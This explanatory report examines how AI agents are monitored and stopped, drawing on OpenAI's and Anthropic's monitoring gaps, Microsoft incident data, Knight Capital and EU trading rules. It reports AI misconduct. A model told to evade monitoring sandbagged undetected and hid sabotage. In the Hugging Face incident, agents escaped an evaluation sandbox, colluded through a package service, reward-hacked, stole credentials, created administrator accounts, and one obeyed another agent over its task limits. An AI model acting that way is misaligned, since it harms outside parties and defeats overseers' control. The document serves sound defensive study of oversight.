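The system can block a conversation only if it recognises the next request as part of that conversation, which explains the second row. The third row is hard to reconcile with "all" unless customers cannot use Astra's tools through that interface. Other safety checks still apply there.

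Even full coverage would not protect G2, the rule that a manager must approve refunds above $200, because the monitor works asynchronously and the agent carries on during the review. A $340 refund may go through before the monitor flags it, and stopping the session does not recover the money. OpenAI advises customers to keep human approval for consequential actions.

When an alert arrives, the retailer's software must stop sending further actions. It must also not retry the blocked task, even though many programs automatically retry failed requests. The alert may include a field indicating that OpenAI has paused the request. This field confirms only that the system registered a block, so the retailer still has to check whether its agent stopped and what it had already done. A blocked conversation generally cannot resume through the API, and a human has to take over the customer's case.

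People who use Astra in ChatGPT or the coding product Codex may get the choice to continue a paused task. OpenAI's *Why was my chat paused or ended as a precaution?* tells them to compare the findings with what they wanted, and to leave the task stopped if they cannot decide. If they continue, the monitor stays on and can pause the task again. In some cases, such as on mobile devices, the chat ends without a detailed explanation.

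OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) warns that the safeguards may interrupt legitimate tasks, including long ones with no obvious connection to cybersecurity.

### Monitoring conversations that staff may not read

A monitor for whole trajectories has to see a lot of private text. Inside OpenAI, the monitor for coding agents reads everything but shows people only the sessions it flags. This arrangement would not suit a hospital or bank that has bought "Zero Data Retention", under which OpenAI keeps neither prompts nor answers after processing a request. (There is an exception for images that may show child sexual abuse.)

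Existing safety checks for these customers examine each interaction separately, so they could miss an attacker who spreads a harmful project over 40 harmless-looking requests. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previews a system called Private Safety Processing, which looks for patterns across related interactions. The text stays on the customer's own infrastructure. OpenAI is also developing an option to keep it on OpenAI's servers, encrypted with keys that only the customer controls. OpenAI's staff see the category and severity of an alert but none of the conversation behind it. In August the company was testing the system with early customers and planned to begin releasing it more widely in September.

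The design protects privacy, but staff who cannot read a flagged conversation cannot tell whether the flag was right. The customer can, but OpenAI finds out only if the customer chooses to share the answer. The monitor's precision could therefore be poor for a long time before OpenAI had good evidence of it.

### When fewer flags are hard to interpret

In OpenAI's simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra is also harder to monitor, because it has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to write down anything incriminating. The *Safety overview* reports that when researchers told Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform without detection and could sometimes hide sabotage.

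Suppose Sol committed 100 violations and the monitor caught 90. If the monitor then flagged Astra 45 times, Astra might have committed 50 violations, with recall unchanged at 90%, or 75 violations, with recall down to 60%. The flag count alone is not enough to tell which happened.

Tests with planted targets help because an attempt on a target appears in the model's actions even if its reasoning never mentions it. In one test, OpenAI gave the models very hard hacking tasks and checked whether they attacked the surrounding security infrastructure instead of solving the tasks. Sol, running without its production safeguards, did so in 56% of runs, and Astra never did. This supports the view that Astra behaves better, but a model may behave differently if it recognises a test. In a later revision of the system card, OpenAI cautioned that observing no failures does not establish reliability across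 settings.

### Gaps in Anthropic's coverage

In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic wrote that its review of internal agents' sessions leaves about 50 trajectories a week for researchers to read, according to ai.rud.is (2026), a blog that examined the report's security content. A steady count of 50 may reflect how many sessions researchers have time to read as much as how often agents misbehave. The monitoring did not cover all agent use, and there were simple ways to disable it. Anthropic left the details out of the public version to keep them out of search indexes and training data.

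The report also disclosed the kind of failure that G4, the promise that the classifier runs on every session, is meant to prevent. About 50,000 contractors had exchanged about 133 million messages with Anthropic's models while a classifier for biological weapons was ineffective. A setting meant for internal use had turned off the blocking and, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the logging too. The gap lasted from May 2025 to April 2026, according to *AI AgentSecurity & Supply Chain* (2026). Comparing daily counts of conversations and classifier results would have exposed it on the first day.

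Anthropic later scanned the stored conversations with its model Claude Sonnet 5. Staff read 62 flagged conversations that were not part of red-teaming and found no misuse that had given an attacker practical help. This is reassuring, though it depends on how much of the misuse the second scan caught. The scan was possible only because Anthropic had kept the transcripts, so a service that retains none could not check for past misuse after a similar gap.

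In other cases the developer had the transcripts but did not examine them in time. During cybersecurity evaluations in 2026, some of Anthropic's models took harmful actions against real systems. The earliest incident happened in April and went undetected for about three months, according to a letter to the company from the office of Rep. Casar in the US Congress. Anthropic began reviewing its transcripts on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. Casar's office argues that nothing suggests Anthropic's own systems would ever have caught the incidents. It is impossible to establish that they never would have, but three months is a long time for a monitor to miss an attack.

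Anthropic has acknowledged that its pre-release audits gave no warning of such severe misbehaviour, and that monitoring becomes harder as models advance. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August), the company reported that it had extended its after-the-fact monitoring to most other internal uses of its leading models as agents.

### How often people notice first

Anthropic's review started because of outside news. In ordinary cloud services, people also often notice a problem before a monitor does, and Microsoft's records show how often. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) examined hundreds of thousands of incidents from June 2020 to February 2024 and compared them with incidents in Microsoft's other cloud services. Several of the researchers worked at Microsoft, so the study is not independent,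 but its data are much broader than a company's account of one monitor.

| | Generative AI services | Other cloud services |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents detected by monitors | 61.7% | 86.3% |
| Incidents detected by people | 38.3% | 13.7% |
| False alarms among monitors' detections | 11.0% | 3.8% |
| False alarms among people's detections | 6.6% | 4.8% |
| Average time to mitigation, in normalised units | 1.12 | 0.65 |

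Excluding false alarms, monitors detected about 61% of incidents in generative AI services and 86% in the other services. The true percentages may be lower because the records leave out incidents that nobody noticed.

The false-alarm figures are percentages of the monitors' reports, so precision was 89%. That is far higher than the 0.9% calculated for the retailer's safety classifier, mainly because the monitors look for different kinds of problems. One of Microsoft's monitors raises an alert when more than 4% of calls to a service fail within an hour. Such failures are frequent enough to count and leave a clear error message. Dangerous advice at a rate of 1 in 10,000 would be ten times the rate G3 allows, but far too rare for a threshold of that kind to detect.

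Chen and colleagues give several reasons why people, not monitors, detected so many of the AI incidents. Nearly half of the AI services were still in development or preview, and engineers had adapted many of the monitors from tools for other kinds of service. The monitors were also less varied, with about 26 distinct monitors per 100 monitor-detected incidents, compared with 74 for other services. Users often reported bad output because a request can succeed technically and still return nonsense.

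Users notice nonsensical output more easily than most breaches of a safety guarantee. If the retailer's agent shows Ms Lee's record to a stranger, Ms Lee doesn't see it happen, and the stranger may have no reason to complain. The retailer therefore should not rely on customers to report breaches of G1 that its monitor misses.

Engineers resolved incidents faster when a monitor had found them, partly because alerts often named the failing service and linked to a troubleshooting guide. About 9% of the incidents that monitors found went to the wrong team or needed another team, compared with 14% of those that people reported. But familiar problems are more likely to have both a monitor and a guide, so engineers may have resolved these incidents faster partly because they were easier.

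The researchers looked more closely at severe incidents that had detailed explanations. Half involved degraded performance, 35.7% failed deployments and 14.5% invalid output. The last group includes content filter failures, which made up 3.8% of the total. Some filters let harmful material through, and others blocked legitimate requests.

The causes were mostly familiar ones:

| Cause | Share of severe incidents |
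|---|---|
| Infrastructure, such as faulty processors | 27.2% |
| Configuration | 24.5% |
| Bugs in code | 21.5% |
| Incorrect use by customers | 14.1% |
| Errors by operators | 12.7% |

The same symptom could have very different causes. Gibberish, for example, might come from a worn-out processor, a wrong setting or a bug, so an alert about bad output gives responders little idea what to repair. Two researchers sorted the incidents by hand and reported almost perfect agreement, but that result came from the best of several rounds of labelling, so the categories are probably somewhat less clear than they appear.

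Engineers rarely waited for a complete repair. Bugs caused 21.5% of the incidents, but only 7.6% of all incidents ended with a code change. Engineers more often improvised a fix for the symptom (22.4%) or rolled back to an earlier version (15.2%), and another 19.7% of incidents resolved without intervention.

One of the code changes did concern safety. Microsoft's engineers added a function that removes certain invisible characters from each request before the model receives it. A language model can read these characters, so an attacker can use them to hide instructions in text that looks harmless to the user.

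## How kill switches are built and when they are used

A kill switch limits the harm from a safety incident while people are still finding out what went wrong. Similarly, Microsoft's engineers often got a service working again without repairing the underlying fault. A kill switch is more useful when responders can choose precisely what to shut down, because someone whose only option is to shut down everything will hesitate.

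### From one refund to the whole model

The retailer's graduated response could have seven steps. The times in this table are plausible ones for such a service, not measurements.

| Step | What must exist beforehand | Time to take effect | What keeps running | What takes over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block an action | A check between the agent and the tool | Milliseconds | The rest of the session | A manager's decision |
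| Pause a session | A way to hold the session and save its state | Seconds | All other sessions | A human colleague |
| Revoke an agent's credentials | A separate credential for each agent, which every tool checks | Seconds to minutes | The conversation, and jobs that other systems have already accepted | Staff with their own credentials |
| Suspend an account | A record of which sessions belong to which account | Seconds to minutes | Service for everyone else | Telephone support |
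| Disable a feature | A setting outside the agent that every server obeys | About a minute | The agent's other work | Staff who do that task by hand |
| Return to an earlier model version | A stored version that works with today's tools | Minutes to hours | The whole service | The earlier model, with its old faults |
| Stop the model everywhere | A list of every place where it runs | Minutes to hours | Any copy missing from the list | Human staff or another supplier's model |

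Blocking an action is the fastest step, but the agent can still try something else, so several blocks in a row should pause the session. The pause must also stop automatic retries. Saving the session's state lets the work continue after a false alarm.

A credential is a digital key that proves to another service what a program may do. Revoking one is harder if the agent has passed part of its authority to sub-agents, which are agents it starts to handle part of a task. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes a legal framework for agents in which revoking a credential also cancels every credential derived from it. Copies of the credential stop working too, but only once the revocation reaches the service the agent is trying to use. If the retailer's payment service refreshes its list of valid credentials every five minutes, a revoked agent may be able to pay refunds for five more minutes.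 A batch of refunds already queued for midnight will still go out unless someone cancels it. When a full stop would be too disruptive, the framework narrows the agent's scope instead, for example by letting it read orders but not change them.

Suspending an account is the right response to a customer who attacks the agent, but it doesn't help if the agent is at fault. The retailer is also a customer of its model provider, which can suspend it. *Beyond Training* (2026) lists four measures for providers: limit the rate of requests, suspend a customer, retire a model version with notice, and shut down the whole platform in a catastrophe. It finds that four vendors offer parts of this. Anthropic's usage policy, for instance, escalates from throttling to suspension to termination. The retailer therefore needs a fallback for stops imposed by its provider. It also can't count on returning to an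 earlier model version, because the provider may have retired that version.

A feature switch works only if it blocks every way to produce the effect it is meant to stop. A switch that disabled refunds but not the store-credit function would have let the agent keep paying.

Stopping a model everywhere is a last resort, but it is sometimes the only option because nobody built a narrower control. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) describes how the US government ordered Anthropic on 12 June 2026 to bar foreign nationals from Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. It restored access in stages and redeployed Fable 5 worldwide on 1 July, after training a classifier to block the bypass the government had cited.

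Some companies now build kill switches that let operators choose how much to stop. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*, Salesforce's MuleSoft sells an "Agent Kill Switch" that halts a single request, a session, an agent or a whole company account, and then blocks the credentials the agent needs. The company claims the switch works even if the agent tries to evade it. OpenAI is developing tools for its own evaluations that halt every run of a certain workload, agent or task type, so responders don't have to track down the runs one by one.

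### Keeping the switch out of the agent's reach

A kill switch must still work when the agent it controls is faulty. If the retailer's switch is a setting that the agent's program checks before each task, a program that gets stuck in the middle of a task never reaches the check. An agent that can edit its settings can also turn itself back on. A switch in the payment service avoids both problems because the service refuses the agent's requests whatever state the agent is in.

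Training a model to obey a stop command is no substitute for controls outside the model. Perez cites a proof by Benavoli and colleagues that an ordinary scale of rewards and penalties can't express the rule that disobeying a shutdown command is never permissible. The penalty would have to be infinitely larger than any reward for finishing a task, so designers would have to rank the command above every other objective. Orseau and Armstrong also found that repeated interruptions can teach systems that learn from rewards to avoid being stopped, or to seek it. Perez concludes that where nobody can ensure a stop from inside the agent, the controls have to be outside it and work without its cooperation.

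Responders need to be able to log in to the kill switch without relying on the servers they want to stop. Using the switch also shouldn't require a new software release, since the release system may be busy, broken or the source of the fault.

### When the monitor itself fails

A crashed monitor raises no alerts, which looks the same as a day with no problems. The usual safeguard is a heartbeat, a signal that the monitor sends every few seconds to a separate program, which raises an alarm if the signal stops. The retailer also needs its planted conversations, because a monitor can keep sending heartbeats while it approves everything.

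The operator must then decide whether the agent stops ("fails closed") or continues unmonitored ("fails open"). For G2, the rule on refunds above $200, stopping is better because customers can wait an hour for a refund, but the retailer may never recover a wrong payment.

Whether to stop the agent is less obvious for G3, the limit on dangerous advice. The agent handles about 7,000 sessions in ten minutes. At the promised rate, an average of 0.07 of them would be dangerous, and a classifier with 90% recall would have caught 0.06. If each interrupted session costs the retailer $1, stopping for ten minutes is worthwhile only if a dangerous session costs more than about $110,000.

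That calculation assumes the classifier failed by chance. An attacker who can crash it will do so just before a harmful request, so the average rate does not apply. Continuing without the classifier would also break G4, the promise that it runs on every session, unless it scores the stored sessions once it is back. A reasonable compromise is to send risky topics to staff immediately, let the rest continue for ten minutes, and stop everything if the classifier is still down.

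### How sure a responder has to be

Suppose an alert has probability p of being a true violation. A needless stop costs C, and a justified stop averts harm H. On average, stopping averts pH and wastes (1 − p)C, so it is worthwhile when

pH > (1 − p)C, which means p > C / (C + H)

The retailer could use this to decide when to switch off the agent's advice on household chemicals. Switching it off unnecessarily would lose $20,000 in staff time and sales. If the agent is giving dangerous answers, switching it off would prevent $200,000 of harm to the customers who would have asked next. Switching it off is therefore worthwhile if the probability that the answers are dangerous is above 20,000 / 220,000, or about 9%.

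A flag from the first classifier, with its precision of 0.9%, falls far below that and calls for review. An alert that has also passed the second review has a probability of 45% and calls for a stop. The daily totals agree. Stopping on all 1,009 flags would waste $20 million to avert $1.8 million of harm. Stopping on the 18 alerts that survive the second review would waste $200,000 to avert about $1.6 million. (These totals treat each stop as separate. A topic that needs switching off 18 times a day should stay off until someone has repaired it.)

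The threshold is lower for a narrower stop. If blocking one reply causes $5 of annoyance and prevents $5,000 of harm when the reply is dangerous, the threshold is 0.1%. The first classifier can therefore block single replies by itself, although the same flag is far too weak to justify switching off the topic.

The threshold also depends on how quickly the harm and the cost of stopping build up. If the $200,000 of harm builds up evenly over ten hours, a half-hour review puts only $10,000 at risk. If a needless stop costs the full $20,000 at once, for example because it cuts off customers mid-conversation, the threshold for stopping before the review rises to 67%, so even the 45% alert should go to a reviewer first. But if the cost of the stop also builds up evenly over ten hours, a half-hour pause costs only $1,000 and the threshold falls back to 9%. Pausing before review is therefore most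 attractive when the pause is easy to undo.

The rule's weakness is that H, the harm averted, is usually a guess. If H is actually $2 million, the threshold drops to 1%, and the 0.9% flag almost reaches it. If H is $20,000, the threshold is 50%, and even the 45% alert falls short. The retailer also has a conflict of interest, because it pays C while its customers suffer much of H. If it counts only its own losses, it will set the threshold too high.

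### People or software

Software can stop an agent within milliseconds at any hour. But it applies the same threshold even to cases its designers never considered, and a mistake in the trigger can shut down a healthy service. A person can ask what the agent was trying to do, but may be asleep, unsure or afraid of being blamed.

People can fail to act even when the hazard is obvious. Perez describes a man who got caught at the bottom of an escalator in a Massachusetts station in February 2026. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes, and none pressed the marked stop button. He died ten days later. The switch worked and everyone had the authority to use it, so neither better engineering nor clearer permission would have helped.

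An automatic kill switch depends on the monitor that triggers it, and monitors can be inconsistent. Axios reports that in ten trials on 40 simulated attacks, Anthropic's monitoring system caught eight of the attacks every time, missed 20 every time, and caught the other 12 only some of the time. A switch connected to such a monitor could stop an attack once and let the same attack through the next time.

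For most operators, it makes sense to let software take narrow, reversible steps and have people decide on wider ones, except when harm is happening faster than people can respond.

OpenAI's August 2026 rule leaves people to decide whether to pause an activity, but makes pausing the default. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), staff pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes of being paged that the alert is false. The technical report that the company published the same day says that the people paged can end the experiment immediately, and gives the violation of a critical security boundary as an example of an alert severe enough for a page. OpenAI was also building software to terminate an evaluation if nobody responds within a short time.

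The rule reverses the usual burden of proof by requiring staff to show that no violation occurred before they continue. With a threshold of 9%, they could continue once they were 91% sure the alarm was false. The technical report's standard is that they determine this "conclusively". If that means 99% sure, the rule implies that continuing after a real violation is 99 times as bad as pausing needlessly, which is defensible for a model that can break into other companies' systems.

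The rule still allows a full hour to pass between the first sign of trouble and the pause, while the activity continues, because the alert alone may take half an hour to arrive. The rule also relies on staff rather than software to enforce it, so it fails if the people on duty decide to make an exception. OpenAI's end goal is "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues", but it gave no date for them.

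An operator that can't stop an activity faster can slow it down instead. Perez notes that no rule can shorten the distance a train needs to brake, so regulators limit trains' speed and keep them apart. The retailer could hold every refund above $200 for an hour before paying it, so that a stop that took the full hour would still block the first bad one.

### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Fast automated errors were a problem in stock trading long before AI agents. On 1 August 2012, the American broker Knight Capital lost over $460 million in about 45 minutes. The US stock market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), described what happened in its order against the firm, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

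Knight's router divided each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to the market. A technician had installed new code on seven of its eight servers and missed the eighth. That server still held an old, unused function, which the new type of order happened to activate. The function no longer detected when it had filled an order, so it kept trading and made over 4 million trades from 212 customer orders.

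Starting at about 8:01, before the market opened at 9:30, an internal system at Knight sent 97 emails that named the router and an error. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. The account that collected the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but no automatic control enforced it. Knight's main risk tool relied on people watching it, did not display the limits, and lagged when trading was heavy.

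Knight had automatic shutdown for certain strategies of one trading group, but it had no procedure to halt trading for this router. Staff looked for the cause while the router kept sending orders. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven healthy servers, which activated the old function there too. Returning to an earlier version during an incident is risky unless the responder knows that version is safe.

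The order establishes which rules Knight broke but explains less reliably why its staff acted as they did. Kitchen Soap's *Counterfactual Thinking, Rules, and The Knight Capital Accident* (2013), by a writer who works in web operations, warns that the order cannot serve as a post-mortem. The lesson about stopping still seems sound. Comparing the trading orders that left the router with those that entered it would have revealed a serious fault within seconds, and a responder could have disconnected the router without knowing anything about the old function.

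SEC Rule 15c3-5, adopted in 2010, already required brokers to have controls that block erroneous orders and orders beyond a set financial limit. Brokers must also review these controls regularly, and their chief executive must certify them each year. The SEC found that Knight had relied on tools that could not block orders, and that it had needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. Knight paid a $12 million penalty in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule.

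The European Union's rules are more specific about the switch itself. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), known as RTS 6, applies to firms that trade by algorithm and requires the following:

- The firm can immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders, at any or all trading venues. The regulation calls this "kill functionality".
- The firm can identify the algorithm and the trader, desk or client behind each order, which makes a narrower stop possible.
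- After a set number of repeated executions, the system disables itself until a designated member of staff turns it back on.
- Two parties monitor trading in real time: the trader in charge, and a risk function that does not report to the trader and can challenge them.
- Alerts come within five seconds of the event.

At Knight's average pace, five seconds meant about 7,400 trades, so even this alert would have come after substantial losses, though still about 45 minutes before the trading ended. Kill functionality cancels only unexecuted orders, so it could not have removed the unwanted positions, worth billions of dollars, that Knight held when it stopped.

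Refunds are similar enough to trades that the retailer can copy much of this. For example, the refund tool could disable itself after 50 refunds above $200 in ten minutes and wait for a named manager. A program can't count instances of dangerous advice without error, so the trading example helps much less with G3.

### Stops that cause harm

Halting a machine with a kill switch does not always make it safe. A driverless car that stops in a traffic lane may cause a collision or block an ambulance, and one that stops on a railway crossing is in more danger than if it had kept moving. If a single command halts a whole fleet, hundreds of cars may block a city's streets. To stop safely, a car must keep driving until it finds somewhere to pull over, which requires a fallback driving system, as in the Simplex architecture.

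Perez finds similar difficulties in older technologies. Stopping an escalator abruptly can injure the people on it. In a chemical plant, an abrupt stop can cause the release it was meant to prevent, so trained operators shut the plant down in a fixed order. On a railway, halting one train affects the trains behind it. RTS 6 addresses the same problem in trading by requiring firms to be able to shut down an algorithm without creating disorderly market conditions.

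Stopping a software agent partway through a task can also cause problems. Suppose a customer wants to exchange a coat, and the retailer stops its agent after it has cancelled the old order but before it has placed the new one. The customer now has no coat on the way, and nobody may notice. The retailer can have such a pair of steps finished or undone as part of the shutdown, but this is only safe if a separate program does it, since the agent may have been stopped because it can no longer be trusted.

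In the cost rule, H has to be the harm the stop averts minus the harm it causes. If braking in a tunnel is more dangerous than driving on, H is negative, so no probability is high enough to justify braking there, and the operator needs a different stop.

### No single plug to pull

Some critics doubt that a kill switch for AI is possible. As Axios puts it, a company can turn off individual servers, but powerful systems run across many of them, so no single switch would stop the whole system. Perez makes a similar argument in legal terms, saying that control over an agent is divided among the model's developer, the cloud service, the operator and the providers of its tools, and that stopping the activity at one point may leave it running at another. A US bill of July 2026 is called the AI Kill Switch Act, but Perez thinks the phrase "kill switch" obscures the harder questions of who may stop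 what, and on what evidence.

The objection is right about AI in general and about any model whose weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, are free to download. It is weaker when applied to a particular operator's agent. The retailer's agent can pay refunds only through the payment service, so a refusal there stops every copy from paying them, however many servers the agent runs on. The objection applies more strongly if the agent has acquired other credentials or started programs elsewhere, because the retailer can't close a route it doesn't know about.

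Several partial stops used together can cover more than a single one. The retailer can block payments, revoke credentials and cut off the agent's network access, and its provider can suspend the account. The Center for a New American Security, a US think tank, went further in 2024, proposing that AI chips should run only with a valid licence, so that withdrawing the licence would cut off a system's computing power. According to Axios, versions of the technology exist, but designers would have to harden them against sophisticated evasion, and the countries with access to such chips would have to coordinate.

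Real incidents suggest that harmful AI systems usually aren't stopped. Perez had two language models from different companies independently classify incidents from a public database, and in about 80% of the 1,213 incidents he retained, there was no stop. Where a stop had been possible, cases of deepfakes, fraud and biased scoring mostly lacked the legal authority to intervene, while cases involving physical harm or agents mostly lacked the technical means. The exact percentage is uncertain because the two models could easily make the same mistakes. The database is also more likely to contain failures than successes, because a system stopped early may never cause the harm that gets an incident recorded.

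### Drills and readiness

Operators seldom use their kill switches, so a switch can stop working without anyone noticing. For example, someone might add a server that doesn't check the setting, or the only person with the password might leave. RTS 6 therefore requires trading firms to review and test their continuity arrangements every year, including those for shutting down an algorithm. Firms must also periodically test whether staff with enough authority can reach each other outside trading hours.

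The retailer could hold a drill at four in the morning, when few customers are online. Someone triggers a page without warning, and the person on duty has to turn off the refund tool. An observer records the time from the page to the last refund, checks that the store-credit function has stopped too, and sees whether staff can handle the waiting customers. The drill should also cover restarting the tool and, on a copy of the system, rolling back to the previous model version, because Knight's untested rollback made its problem worse.

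Survey results suggest that few organisations could be confident of halting an AI system quickly. The professional association ISACA polled more than 3,400 people worldwide who work in IT audit, governance, security and privacy. It found that 56% did not know how quickly they could halt an AI system because of a security incident, while 32% believed they could do it within 60 minutes (ISACA, *AI Pulse Poll reveals rampant uncertainty on enterprise landscape*, 2026). In the same poll, 39% did not know whether their organisation had a documented process for shutting down an AI system (IDM, *Most AI Initiatives miss Expected ROI*, 2026).

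The European results were slightly worse. Of 681 respondents, 59% did not know how quickly their organisation could halt an AI system during a security incident, and 21% said theirs could do so within half an hour, according to SecurityBrief UK's *European firms lack AI shutdown plans, survey finds* (2026).

These figures measure what respondents believe, so they could be too low or too high. An auditor may not know the answer even when engineers in the same organization do. But the 32% may be too optimistic, since respondents gave estimates rather than the results of a drill. "Halt an AI system" is also vague, because one respondent may have thought of switching off a chatbot on a website and another of removing a model from every product that uses it.

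## The Hugging Face incident of July 2026 as a test of detection and shutdown

In July 2026, AI agents escaped from an internal OpenAI evaluation and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that its customers' agents run with, including the classifiers that block hacking requests, to measure what the models could do without them. The incident is therefore weak evidence about the customer product. It is much better evidence about detection and response, because OpenAI has published the times of its alerts and decisions, some of them to the minute, while most organisations can only guess how long they would need to halt an AI system.

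The evaluation, ExploitGym, tests whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. It depended on two invariants, that no agent reaches the public internet and that no agent communicates with agents on other tasks. Both failed through one internal service that supplied software packages to agents across many runs. Agents left each other messages in this service and used flaws in it to reach the internet. They then found login credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed. Using these and flaws in Hugging Face's own systems, they ran commands on 41 production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from the first command on one server to administrator access across several groups of servers in less than 13 hours.

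A research model that OpenAI never intended to release did most of this, with some help from the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol. After the incident, OpenAI tested how often models attack infrastructure during ExploitGym and found that running them with ChatGPT's own instructions and surrounding software could reduce the rate by a factor of more than 100.

### Three warnings before the breach

| Date | Signal or decision | Distance from the first breach on 11 July |
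|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team sees an agent using the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | About 46 days before |
| 27 June | An alert reports scanning of the internal network, and on-call staff advise that the evaluation need not stop | 14 days before |
| 4–5 July | The package service fails, and an alert leads to repairs | 6 days before |
| 7 July | Evaluations resume | 4 days before |
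| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again | 3 days before |
| 11–13 July | Agents compromise Hugging Face | |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses a breach | 5 days after |
| 19 July | An alert leads OpenAI to stop the evaluation | 8 days after |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents with the breach | 9 days after |

The alert of 27 June came one day after agents had gained administrator rights over the package service. Responders traced the scanning to an ExploitGym run and saw that the agents were using the service as a message board and as a way into the rest of the network. The on-call staff still advised that the run did not need to be stopped.

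OpenAI gives no reason for that advice. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, criticizes the company's report for including none of its employees' reasoning. One plausible explanation is that a network scan looked like part of the job because ExploitGym asks agents to hack. The retailer could make the same mistake if its own automated attacker tries overnight to open other customers' records, since staff will tend to blame the test for every alert about G1, including a real one. They would need to check what the attacker had reached, because a test that touches a real customer's record has exceeded its limits.

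A pause would also have caused little delay. When evaluations did stop, after the outage, they resumed within about two days. Even a modest probability of serious trouble therefore justified stopping them on 27 June.

On 5 July the responders acted much more decisively. They found an unauthorised user account and evidence of an administrator-level compromise, took the service offline the same day and revoked the agents' credentials. They also blocked the known route and reported the flaw to the service's developer. This was a sensible response to a security hole, but it did not remove the agents' incentive to look for another. The rebuilt service went online at 01:16 on 6 July (all times are UTC). The company's chronology lists three failed attempts to reach outside addresses that afternoon. An attempt succeeded at 00:06 on 8 July, less than 47 hours after the rebuilt service went online.

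By then, people in at least two parts of the company had seen the message board, but the leaders responsible for the response on 5 July did not know that it existed or why it mattered. The monitoring tools had therefore partly worked, and the early failure was mainly in interpretation and escalation. OpenAI more or less accepts this. It wrote in its technical report of 26 August that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, and in its blog post of the same day that they "should have".

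A stop on 27 June might not have prevented the breach. The research model had trained during the weeks when agents could already use the message board and reach the internet, so ending one run would not have removed the habit of leaving the sandbox. A pause would have helped only if someone had used it to find out why agents kept doing this, and had kept the evaluation closed until they knew.

### From the alert to the stop

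Eleven and a half days passed between the renewed internet access on 8 July and the alert on 19 July. Hugging Face had cut the agents off on 13 July without knowing that they were OpenAI's. On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face disclosed the breach, OpenAI contacted it as an ordinary customer to ask whether OpenAI's own data had been affected.

The alert that finally led to a stop concerned something else. Agents had turned to OpenAI's own infrastructure, and a security tool noticed unusual requests involving account permissions. This was luck to some extent, because an attack confined to Hugging Face might have stayed hidden from OpenAI for longer. What happened next on 19 July shows the cost of investigating while the agents keep running:

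| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:03 | The security tool raises an alert |
| 14:43 | Agents steal credentials and use them to read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the security tool itself |
| 15:59 | Agents gain full control of an underlying machine |
| 16:48 | An agent creates an administrator account |
| 17:34 | An agent solves the hacking challenge that OpenAI had assigned |
| 17:37 | Responders begin to stop the evaluation |

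The stop began 5 hours and 34 minutes after the alert. Under the page-and-pause rule that OpenAI adopted later, responders paged at 12:03 would have had to pause the runs by 12:33 unless they could show the alert was false. That deadline was more than two hours before the agents read the secrets.

The next day, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with an outside service. They contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of those credentials. Hugging Face had also seen the name of OpenAI's package server in its own investigation. OpenAI told Hugging Face about the connection that day and informed the public on 21 July.

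### A shutdown that took ten days

On 20 July, after the active runs were stopped, OpenAI blocked ExploitGym from starting at all and at first denied outbound network access to every workload in that research environment. Responders removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created and disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages. OpenAI also paused its leading models in research clusters wherever a run could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then cleared the workloads one at a time.

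Removing what the agents left behind mattered as much as stopping them. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that on 19 July a second internal model found key material left by earlier agents and used it to create a new administrator credential for itself. If responders had stopped only the first, the second could have continued the first model's work.

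By 23 July, staff reported that every workload using the research model's family had shut down, and OpenAI locked the weights. On 25 July it stopped all training and inference (running a trained model) for the research model and models derived from it. OpenAI does not explain what was left to stop after the 23rd. On 29 July, ten days after the first stop and six days after the report that everything was off, staff found and shut down one more checkpoint (a copy saved during training) that was still receiving a little traffic.

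The retailer would have the same problem if a team had set up a second copy of its agent for a pilot in another country and never added it to the list of running copies. Comparing the list with actual usage, such as the provider's bill for each model, would expose that copy sooner than asking every team.

OpenAI later extended the shutdown from this family to its other work, pausing reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold on 26 August.

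### OpenAI's account of the causes

The agents were trying to cheat. In reinforcement learning, a model may discover that an unintended shortcut earns the same reward as an honest solution, and training then makes the model more likely to use the shortcut. OpenAI reviewed stored reasoning from the training runs behind the research model and found that its attempts to probe the surrounding infrastructure had become more common over time, and that some had earned full marks. One agent, for example, had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It broke into the place where the original was stored and copied it.

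Impossible tasks made this worse. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks (22%), yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as one that a model had solved. The agents rarely gave up, and the longer OpenAI let them work, the more likely they were to join the board. OpenAI now wants to reward models for recognising a broken task and stopping.

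OpenAI traces the message board to training in which models learned to work together through an official tool. Some generalised this to unapproved channels. They also accepted instructions from one another too easily. In one exchange, an agent paused after noting that its task didn't cover attacks on outside systems. Another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated the message as authorisation and continued.

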